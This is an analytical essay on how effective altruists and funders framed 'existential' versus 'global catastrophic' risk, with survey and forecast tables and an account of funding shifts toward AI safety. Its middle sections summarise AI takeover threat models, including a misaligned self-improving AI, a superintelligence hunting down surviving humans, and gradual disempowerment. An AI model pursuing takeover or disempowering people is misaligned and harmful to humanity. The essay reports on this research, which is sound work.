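MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* was about to appear, wrote a reply to Alexander. Citing some early message tests, he doubted that "existential risk" was clearly the more appealing phrase, but his main objection was that it is dangerous to promote a means instead of the goal behind it. For example, campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to replace beef with chicken, which harms many more animals. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

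He described three ways the same thing could happen with existential risk. People who joined only to prevent extinction might ignore the danger that somebody uses well-controlled AI to lock in bad values. Others might learn how powerful AI could be, decide the benefits to themselves were worth a small risk, and try to speed up its development. If progress in AI slowed, recruits who had joined because of the emergency might leave.

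Nanda answered that nobody works on AI risk without first accepting that the risk is real, so teaching longtermism first only adds a step. He had met very few people who accepted the risk but rationally chose to work on something more pressing because they didn't care about future people. He also worried that people who rejected longtermism would feel unwelcome even though they agreed about the danger. His reply works well for recruitment, but it doesn't address the possibility that enthusiastic recruits will speed up AI, because they may accept that the risk is real and weigh it differently.

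One reader of the exchange noticed a difference that Alexander had missed. A longtermist wants to reduce the risk permanently, because humanity is unlikely to survive for millions of years if each century carries a high chance of disaster. Someone who cares only about people alive today wants the risk to be low during those people's lifetimes. Both would fund a vaccine, but only the longtermist has much reason to build institutions that might keep dangerous technology under control for a thousand years.

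### The 2023 debate over "global catastrophic risk"

In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel (2023) applied the argument to recruitment. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment under the longtermist label. She thought recruiters should talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism, because they were losing capable people who found the movement's philosophy too abstract. She also found it slightly dishonest to introduce people to general ideas about doing good while expecting them to end up working on AI.

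Zabel gave the best evidence against her own proposal when she said she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come through concern about existential risk alone. Ollie Base, a reader, imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people to give to effective charities. They might then have taken much longer to notice AI. Recruiting people to a movement's current conclusion may make that conclusion harder to change.

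By the autumn of 2023 Open Philanthropy had put "Global Catastrophic Risks" in the name of Zabel's team. That November, Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, objected to the wider shift to this phrase, partly because it does not distinguish between 99 and 100 per cent of people dying. He guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations, and thought it wrong to give people one reason for acting while privately relying on another. He also doubted that work on these risks beats global health or animal welfare for people who care only about present generations. If it does not, recruits who come to believe that longtermism is false ought to leave, but those who never learned the argument for longtermism would not know to.

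Replies to Barnes's post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* challenged his account of the motives. A technical AI safety researcher wrote that he was not a longtermist and expected more colleagues like him, so "global catastrophic risk" was accurate because it included them. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, said it had chosen the phrase to cover donors with different reasons for giving, and that the phrase also covered some projects only a longtermist would fund. Zabel said she had drafted her essay in the summer of 2022, months before the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX damaged the movement's reputation. She said she had come to prefer "global catastrophic risk" to "longtermism" because she increasingly believed that powerful AI would come soon.

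One respondent thought the earlier pitch had been more dishonest, because telling people that they and everyone they know might die is misleading if the speaker takes seriously only disasters that kill nearly everyone. This criticism applies less to Nanda than to most, since he had written that the collapse of civilisation mattered to him about as much as extinction, but it is fair when a strict longtermist borrows his pitch.

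Barnes asked one of his critics whether an impartial donor with almost no belief in longtermism should give to AI safety ahead of global health. The critic said yes. Another critic, from the Effective Institutions Project, said the group's rough calculations had favoured preventing catastrophes even over a ten-year period, though it had not yet compared this with animal welfare. He argued that global health had earned its reputation in comparison with other causes that have well-developed evidence, and that other work becomes competitive once a donor accepts very uncertain estimates. Barnes admitted that he had not done the calculations. Neither side estimated how much a given sum would reduce the risk, so the $5,000 comparison cannot settle the question.

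In a later forum discussion, *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?*, one participant agreed that people can support work on global catastrophic risks without longtermism, but said longtermism still clearly affects how a funder such as Open Philanthropy sets its priorities. This fits the calculations above, where many of the same projects stay on the list without the far future, but refuges move down and work on nuclear war moves up. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely this century as a nuclear war that destroys humanity's potential.

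### A future that is safe but mediocre

Barnes's further objection applies to both labels. Suppose humanity avoids every catastrophe but achieves only 1 per cent of what it could have. Preventing extinction then raises the value of the future from nothing to 1 per cent, while going from there to the best future would add 99 times as much. Work on such improvements aims for a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is, whether or not a disaster is involved. Someone who joins the cause to prevent catastrophes has no obvious reason to do this work.

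MacAskill developed this idea in 2025 in a series of essays called *Better Futures*. He treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how well things go if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving humanity can expect a tenth of the best achievable value. The future is then worth 8 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, whereas ensuring that survivors achieve the best possible future would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. This comparison measures how much is at stake in each problem but doesn't measure how easy each is to work on, and it is clearer how to stockpile masks than how to improve the values of a distant society.

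A comfortable but mediocre future, like a permanent halt to technology, is not a "global catastrophic risk" under definitions that require deaths. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe probably covers a future worth only a tenth of the best one, but Greaves's does not cover a mediocre future that people expected all along, because no event has lowered their expectations.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the premise, shared by MacAskill and most longtermists, that the expected future is enormous. In *High Risk, Low Reward* he points out that people who stress how dangerous this century is should also expect a short future, unless the danger later passes. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, say 20 per cent, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries of value, counting this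 one, so its prospects today are worth 80 per cent of five, or four. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk were 1 per cent a century, removing this century's risk would raise the total from 99 to 100. The gain in both cases is one century's worth of value, which is large but far from astronomical.

Longtermists usually reply that the danger will pass, because humanity will learn to control its technology or spread beyond Earth. The risk would have to fall almost to zero. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites Thorstad's doubts but finds a counter-argument by Richard Chappell persuasive. Longtermists can also say that even a small probability of reaching such safety keeps the expected number of future people very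 high, but their case then depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

One reply to *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* used Thorstad's work to challenge Barnes's choice between present people and an astronomical future. A person can doubt that the distant future has much expected value and still care about the next few generations. On Thorstad's constant-risk model, they could value eliminating this century's risk as much as a whole century of human life, which is worth more than the remaining lives of everyone now alive.

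## Where artificial intelligence ranks under each label

How high artificial intelligence ranks among the hazards a donor might work on depends on how bad a disaster the donor has in mind. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference put AI near the bottom of a list of hazards that might kill a million people this century, but joint top of a list of those that might kill everyone.

### Bostrom's list and the 2008 volume

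In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed eleven "bangs", or sudden extinctions, roughly from most to least probable, as a starting point for discussion. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person) fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone will shut it down. An engineered virus was fifth and an asteroid or comet tenth. In his example of the danger from AI, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device.

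AI, or something close to it, also appears in all three of the "shrieks" he named, in which humanity's successors achieve only a small part of what was possible. Besides the small group that controls the first superintelligence, he described a superintelligence with faulty goals that takes over, and a human mind that is copied onto a computer and improves itself until nobody can resist it. AI therefore qualified as an existential risk in several ways, whereas asteroids appear only among the bangs.

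AI was less prominent in the 2008 volume, where it had one of the thirteen hazard chapters. The broader label also covered hazards, such as supervolcanoes, that Bostrom had left off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the AI chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). It begins with the danger that people think they understand AI when they don't. They imagine a machine with human motives, although human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. An AI could destroy people without hating them if it had another use for the matter they are made of. Its programmers might give it a goal slightly different from the one they meant, and the mistake might not show while the machine was weak. If the AI could then improve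 its own design, it might become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could correct it. Yudkowsky concludes that people must learn how to build an AI with reliably good goals before anyone builds a powerful one. The "positive" in his title refers to the help such an AI could give against other hazards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had no past AI disasters from which to estimate a probability, as astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact from craters. He did not insist on the word "existential". He and five colleagues called the same risk "catastrophic" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves keep doing so until they far surpass human intelligence.

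### The 2008 conference survey

The organisers of the conference, held on 17–20 July 2008, gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers but not how many people replied. The last column below shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a billion deaths.

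| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction as a share of "1 billion dead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
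| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Any cause | Not given | Not given | 19% | Not applicable |

AI ranks seventh of the eight hazards as a cause of a million deaths, ties for fifth as a cause of a billion deaths, and ties for first as a cause of extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second for a million deaths to seventh for extinction. A funder using these figures would start with wars and natural pandemics to prevent deaths by the million, but with nanotechnology weapons and AI to prevent extinction.

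The rows are not quite comparable. Participants estimated the total killed in all wars over nine decades, but only the number killed in the biggest pandemic, which makes war look worse at the lower thresholds. The row for all wars also includes nuclear wars, which have their own row.

Both medians can be 5 per cent even if most respondents see some chance that an AI will kill a billion people and leave survivors. Suppose three people put the chance of a billion deaths at 3, 5 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 1, 5 and 8 per cent, respectively. Both medians are 5 per cent, but the first and third people think an AI might kill a billion people without killing everyone. The shares in the last column are only a rough guide for the same reason.

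Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of the "unpacking" bias, in which people judge an event more likely when they see a list of the ways it can happen. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do.

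The participants' advice to policymakers did not follow their ranking of extinction risks. Several called for nuclear disarmament or smaller arsenals, although they had ranked nuclear war only fifth. They disagreed about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some wanted governments not to fund the work, and others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop the technologies first. Nuclear disarmament was an established policy with a known method, and AI had no comparable policy in 2008.

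### Whether an AI would leave survivors

Luke Muehlhauser gave a reason for the unusual AI row. He expected enough people to outlast most disasters in bunkers, but in a passage that Beckstead quoted on the GiveWell blog, he argued that a superintelligence, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, could "intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" whom it recognised as threats to its goals. He thought this might make AI the most urgent existential risk.

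The web essay *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an AI might kill people to prevent them from building a competitor, even if it didn't want them dead for any other reason. People who had already built one superintelligence might build another, and an AI would find it much easier to kill them than to monitor them all and stop every attempt.

In January 2014 the question divided people who otherwise agreed on a good deal. The transcript of a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) begins with Yudkowsky realizing he should have searched for "global catastrophic risk" to find the views of Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky said that a sharp distinction between existential and global catastrophic risk was not very important. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large slice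 for global catastrophe and a tiny one for extinction. Yudkowsky accepted both charts but argued that the event that decides whether humanity ever reaches the stars would probably be something that is not happening yet, such as a self-improving AI. Karnofsky agreed that this could come from nowhere, and had already predicted that the others would call AI a "super-special case". The two labels therefore lead to similar priorities for someone who thinks mainly about climate change, but quite different ones for someone who thinks mainly about AI.

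Beckstead made his own exception for AI only tentatively. He thought a survivable disaster from deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a powerful machine with the wrong values.

Others think the chance of survivors is higher. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, not 99. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's website, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call human extinction the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI, though not a certain one. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* disputes the whole path from rogue AI to human extinction. It describes several checkpoints that the AI would have to pass along the way,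 and suggests using them as warning signs of when to prioritize the danger.

If the commenter is right, AI's rank depends on which definition of existential risk a person uses. A takeover that left billions of people alive but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the 2022 US law, which counts only extinction. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, another online essay, attributes nearly half of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 to AI. It calls AI the most important category of global catastrophic risk from the standpoint of existential catastrophe, because AI disasters would be much harder to recover from than others.

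### AI disasters without a takeover

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both had in mind a superintelligence that overpowers humanity. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, thought machines might gain control of the future quite suddenly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and cites Ord's remark that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. She also describes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes an irrecoverable collapse.

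Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices run homes and cities. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. People with little training use AI to design pathogens, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to control. For example, people who no longer trust official information will not respond well to an outbreak. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, whose small individual harms add up to a large one.

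The 2008 survey could not have captured Kasirzadeh's scenario because participants estimated how many people superintelligent AI would kill, and the scenario does not require superintelligence. A participant who expected something like it would probably have counted the deaths under wars or pandemics rather than AI.

Kasirzadeh aims to show that the accumulative path is possible, but gives no probability for it. She also leaves open how to determine how much damage is too much. Her scenario counts as existential only if the collapse is permanent, which is as uncertain as it is after a nuclear war, and it involves no AI trying to kill the survivors. If most AI risk is accumulative, Muehlhauser's reason for treating AI differently largely disappears. AI would look more like pandemics and war, with many survivable disasters for each one that ends humanity's prospects.

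Humanity could also lose control gradually, without any collapse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people may lose the power to correct them. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover, and each step may look sensible to the company or government that takes it.

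Such a future, like a permanent halt to technology, need not kill anyone, but it could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) discusses AI and global catastrophic risks, but defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as extinction, which could include such a future.

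### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The 2008 questionnaire took participants a few minutes, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered similar questions, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were experts, mostly in particular hazards, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They argued in teams and could win money by writing persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

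A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results, gives the totals for all causes. In the table of median chances by 2100, the expert figures for each hazard come from specialists in that hazard, and the share is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

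| Hazard | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Experts: share | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Superforecasters: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 25% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 20% | 6% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 11% |

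The superforecasters' ranking changes with the threshold, as the 2008 ranking did. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. On their figures, about one in five survivable AI catastrophes would have to prevent recovery for such catastrophes to threaten the long-run future as much as extinction by AI. For nuclear war, the figure is about one in fifty.

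The specialists' answers give less support to the idea that AI is unique. AI ranks first on both thresholds, but its share is lower than that of engineered pathogens, which somebody might also design to kill everyone. However, the AI figures come from people who study AI and the pathogen figures from people who study biology, so a difference between the rows may reflect the specialists' temperament more than the hazards.

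Participants also divided imaginary money among the hazards, and both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters imagined a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks and divided $50 billion among them, giving nuclear war the largest share. They may have thought nuclear war was the larger problem but AI the more neglected one.

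The exact numbers may be unreliable. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with examples of rare events. An institute employee expected the answer format to have a smaller effect on tournament participants. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the researchers said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the figures could be too high or too low. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes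 the 2008 medians as more reasonable, though out of date.

The tournament did not cover existential risk in Bostrom's sense. For AI, estimates of that risk could be higher than those for catastrophe, since humans could permanently lose control without a tenth of humanity dying. One reader guessed instead that they would fall between the figures for extinction and catastrophe. The institute came closer to measuring existential risk in a 2024 follow-up with a small group of people worried about AI and another of sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. When they considered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing, both groups put the chance at 30 per cent or more. Much of their apparent disagreement about AI was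 about how soon a disaster might come and how bad it would have to be.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had given about a 2 per cent chance, and experts about 9 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's commentary, reports that accuracy on near-term questions was not correlated with views on existential risk.

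These results suggest that the superforecasters' figures for AI are too low even by their own reasoning, though they don't show which group to believe about extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed that AI as capable as humans, or powerful enough to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070. Anyone who now expects such AI sooner than they did in 2022 has reason to raise their estimate too.

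### Two public lists

Some of the best-known comparisons between AI and other hazards include no probabilities. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

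The sentence names extinction as the danger from AI and uses neither "existential" nor "global catastrophic". It places AI alongside, but not above, two hazards that both experts and superforecasters consider much more likely to cause a survivable catastrophe than extinction. Readers who fear pandemics because they kill millions can agree with it, as can readers who care only about extinction. Others soon substituted the philosophers' word, "existential". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, on researchers "declaring AI an existential threat to humanity".

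The US government's list comes from an assessment of global catastrophic risk required by a 2022 law. RAND, an American research organisation, prepared the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. It covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It leaves out nanotechnology, which ranked joint first for extinction in 2008. The researchers treated AI largely as something that could make other disasters worse, for example by helping someone cause a pandemic, but they also considered that people might lose power to it.

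RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered extinction separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examining how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but thought it would be immensely difficult to cause and would require an AI that pursued it and could keep running without human help. They thought nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI started it. A pathogen might come close, but the AI would then have to reach the isolated communities that survived, which Muehlhauser thought a superintelligence could do.

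## What funders called the cause and what they paid for

RAND wrote its assessment because Congress had asked the government for one. Much of the money for the wider field has come from a few private donors, who could name the cause as they liked.

### Donors who spoke of existential risk

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was the third founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Since 2019 he has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on an effective altruist forum in 2026, reports that the fund gave $35 million in 89 grants in 2025 and that most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. Tallinn wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and also supports constructive uses such as AI for healthcare. His funding therefore roughly matches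 the Cambridge centre's name, although his own fund's name mentions only survival and flourishing.

In January 2015, Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on AI safety through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn also helped to found. At the time, the institute described its aim as reducing existential risks, but it announced the gift as money to keep AI beneficial. The open letter from its conference that month called for AI that was "robust and beneficial". Computer scientists could apply for grants without having any opinion about human extinction.

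In July 2015 the institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI strategy that Bostrom would run jointly at Oxford and Cambridge, and many of the others went to university computer scientists. Open Philanthropy also contributed $1.2 million, according to *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, an online database about the field.

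### Open Philanthropy's rankings of 2014 and 2015

Open Philanthropy's staff had spent 2014 deciding which global catastrophic risks to work on. In his survey that year, Berger judged that these risks did well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody gets practice in dealing with them, and a funder would struggle to know whether it had made one less likely. He tentatively concluded that the importance and neglectedness of these risks outweighed their poor tractability.

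He set natural hazards aside early because he put their expected toll at perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year. NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the asteroids big enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries, which left about a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an impact in the next century. Volcanoes were more worrying, with up to a 1 per cent chance this century of an eruption that would cause major crop failures, but nobody could prevent an eruption and predictions were poor.

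Nuclear weapons lost for a different reason. Berger thought they could do as much extreme harm as his leading candidates, but philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security, and hundreds of millions on climate change. He knew of no other hazard that received as much as $10 million. He then ranked three candidates:

| Rank | Hazard | Why it ranked high | What worried him |
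|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biosecurity, meaning pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous research | It combined a present threat, especially influenza, with a larger future one. The US government spent about $5 billion in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation active in the area. | He didn't yet know what a philanthropist should fund |
| 2 | Geoengineering, mainly deliberate cooling of the planet | It might be a cheap, fast response to extreme warming, and one small country might try it alone and start a conflict. Research received about $10 million a year worldwide. | The research might weaken efforts to cut emissions |
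| 3 | Artificial intelligence | Machines might outperform people at most intellectual work within decades | Most AI researchers did not regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk |

Berger would normally have deferred to most experts, but he kept AI on the list partly because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified their lack of concern. He thought such an assessment would be worth funding even if it concluded that they were right. He expected AI to receive less money than the other two, and was not confident that it belonged above some hazards he had left out.

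In a note included in the post, Karnofsky wrote that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did, because the stakes were large enough to justify work with only a small chance of making a difference. He wanted well-funded, full-time efforts advised by mainstream computer scientists, and believed that none existed. He guessed that researchers were neglecting something useful, though he thought they might instead have good reason to believe that nothing needed doing yet.

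The two men used the same label and definition, but they disagreed about how far to trust expert opinion and how much a small chance of an enormous benefit is worth. Berger's test for the top three was close to an existential one, since he looked for harm extreme enough that it would probably change civilisation's long-term course substantially. Using the term "global catastrophic risk" did not lead him to favour hazards that kill many people but do no lasting damage.

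Early the next year, Open Philanthropy (2015) ranked biosecurity alone at the top and made hiring a specialist for it the highest priority. AI was in the second tier, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that addressed several risks at once. The staff thought biosecurity the most threatening hazard on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", but they ranked AI lower partly because few people worked on it and partly because they didn't know what would be left to fund after Musk's $10 million.

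Open Philanthropy's staff had paused their investigation of AI when they heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning its conference, and two people attended on their behalf. Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The open letter convinced the staff that a wide variety of relevant experts saw real risks in AI and thought that useful research could begin. The letter largely answered Berger's worry from the previous year.

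### AI after 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance within 20 years of "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy defines as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. As in his 2014 note, he argued that the stakes were very large and that few people were working on the problem, but he could now also point to mainstream researchers who were willing to work on it.

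In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, the one computer scientist Berger had named in 2014 as worried about powerful AI. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, nearly twice the $16 million it gave that year to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a leading biosecurity group. Open Philanthropy used the label "global catastrophic risks" throughout these years.

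No single count covers the whole period since then, but the available figures all point towards a large rise in AI's share:

| Period | What the AI figure includes | AI | All causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | Grants that an outside analyst classed as AI safety | $336 million | $2.8 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | Public grants from the AI fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund | About $400 million | About $1 billion | About 40% |
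| 2026 | A forecast | $1 billion | $2 billion | About 50% |

The first row comes from Longterm Wiki, which cites an analysis on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The AI figures in the other two rows come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose numbers are often best guesses. The 2025 figure leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish and includes some that were only partly about AI. The figure for 2017 to 2024 may be too low, because some money for AI went through the team that recruits people for the whole field. By 2025 that team had given more than $440 million in over 1,270 grants, focusing especially on biosecurity and AI.

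In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Total giving grew by a little over half, so their share of the total rose from roughly 7 per cent to roughly 16. Berger explained that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier to do. He wrote that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and was now short mainly of money and people. He admitted that he had at first doubted his colleagues' view of AI's importance.

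The 2026 forecast is the least reliable figure. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year. It had promised $1 billion for 2026 to the charities GiveWell recommends, nearly all of them in global health. If AI received the other billion, nothing would be left for pandemics, farm animals or housing. Either the AI forecast is too high or the total will exceed $2 billion, which is possible since Berger told Smith that spending so far was more than twice the previous year's. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

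Funding for global health has not shrunk to make room for AI. In November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations had reached $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for an expanded malaria programme. We therefore can't confidently predict that AI's share of funding will keep rising.

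### The renamings and their reasons

Open Philanthropy used "near-termism" as the counterpart to "Longtermism" until 2021, when it made Berger co-chief executive. The name covered its work on global health, science and farm animals. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy explained that "near-termism" wrongly suggested that this work didn't value future generations. The replacement, "Global Health and Wellbeing", describes the results the grants are meant to produce. The other portfolio was called "Longtermism", after the philosophical view, for a while longer.

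Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for also renaming that portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". The first was that the risks could threaten many people's lives in the near future, so they were relevant even to someone with no interest in the distant future. The second was that the new name better matched "Global Health and Wellbeing", since both now referred to something in the world rather than a moral theory.

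Staff also changed the question they asked about grants. In 2021 the longtermist team asked something like how much a grant would raise the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". Staff later asked how much a grant would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. A sealed refuge might score well on the first question and badly on the second, while masks do well on both.

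Yet the programmes hardly changed. In 2021 the longtermist side consisted of biosecurity, AI and efforts to recruit people who wanted to protect the long-run future. After the renaming it had the same three programmes plus forecasting. Nuclear war, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms had no programmes of their own, although "global catastrophic risk" includes survivable disasters and would cover all three.

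Other organisations moved in the same direction. Giving What We Can renamed its cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", a change its researcher had defended in reply to Barnes. The Longtermism Fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can stopped handling the fund's publicity, but said it did so to evaluate Longview's grants more independently, not to avoid an association with the brand. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025, began as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and was later called Polaris Ventures.

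In October 2025 the AI programme became "Navigating Transformative AI". Barnes had suspected that the earlier change was made for public relations, and this time Open Philanthropy openly cited a public misunderstanding. Some people thought it opposed AI or technology in general, although it was a major funder of science. In a version of the announcement for LessWrong's readers, it added that it preferred a shorter name, and one that described its aims instead of what it opposed.

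It also wanted to be able to fund work on the benefits of AI, though it expected the vast majority of grants to still go toward preventing catastrophes. Its view of the danger had not changed, and it still found extinction through loss of control over AI "scarily plausible".

In a footnote to that announcement, the funder concedes that its new work could be described as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes. "Global catastrophic risk" is a poor name for such work, since humanity could miss those outcomes without anyone dying, while "existential risk" fits better because Bostrom's definition includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential. The funder could have argued that the philosophers' term already covered its wider aims, but it judged that a plainer name would serve its audiences better. That is probably right, since few people outside the field would guess that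 "existential risk" includes a comfortable but disappointing future.

The change to Coefficient Giving the next month had little to do with catastrophes. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna said Berger changed the name to reflect that the organisation now explicitly serves many donors. Money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz had more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million.

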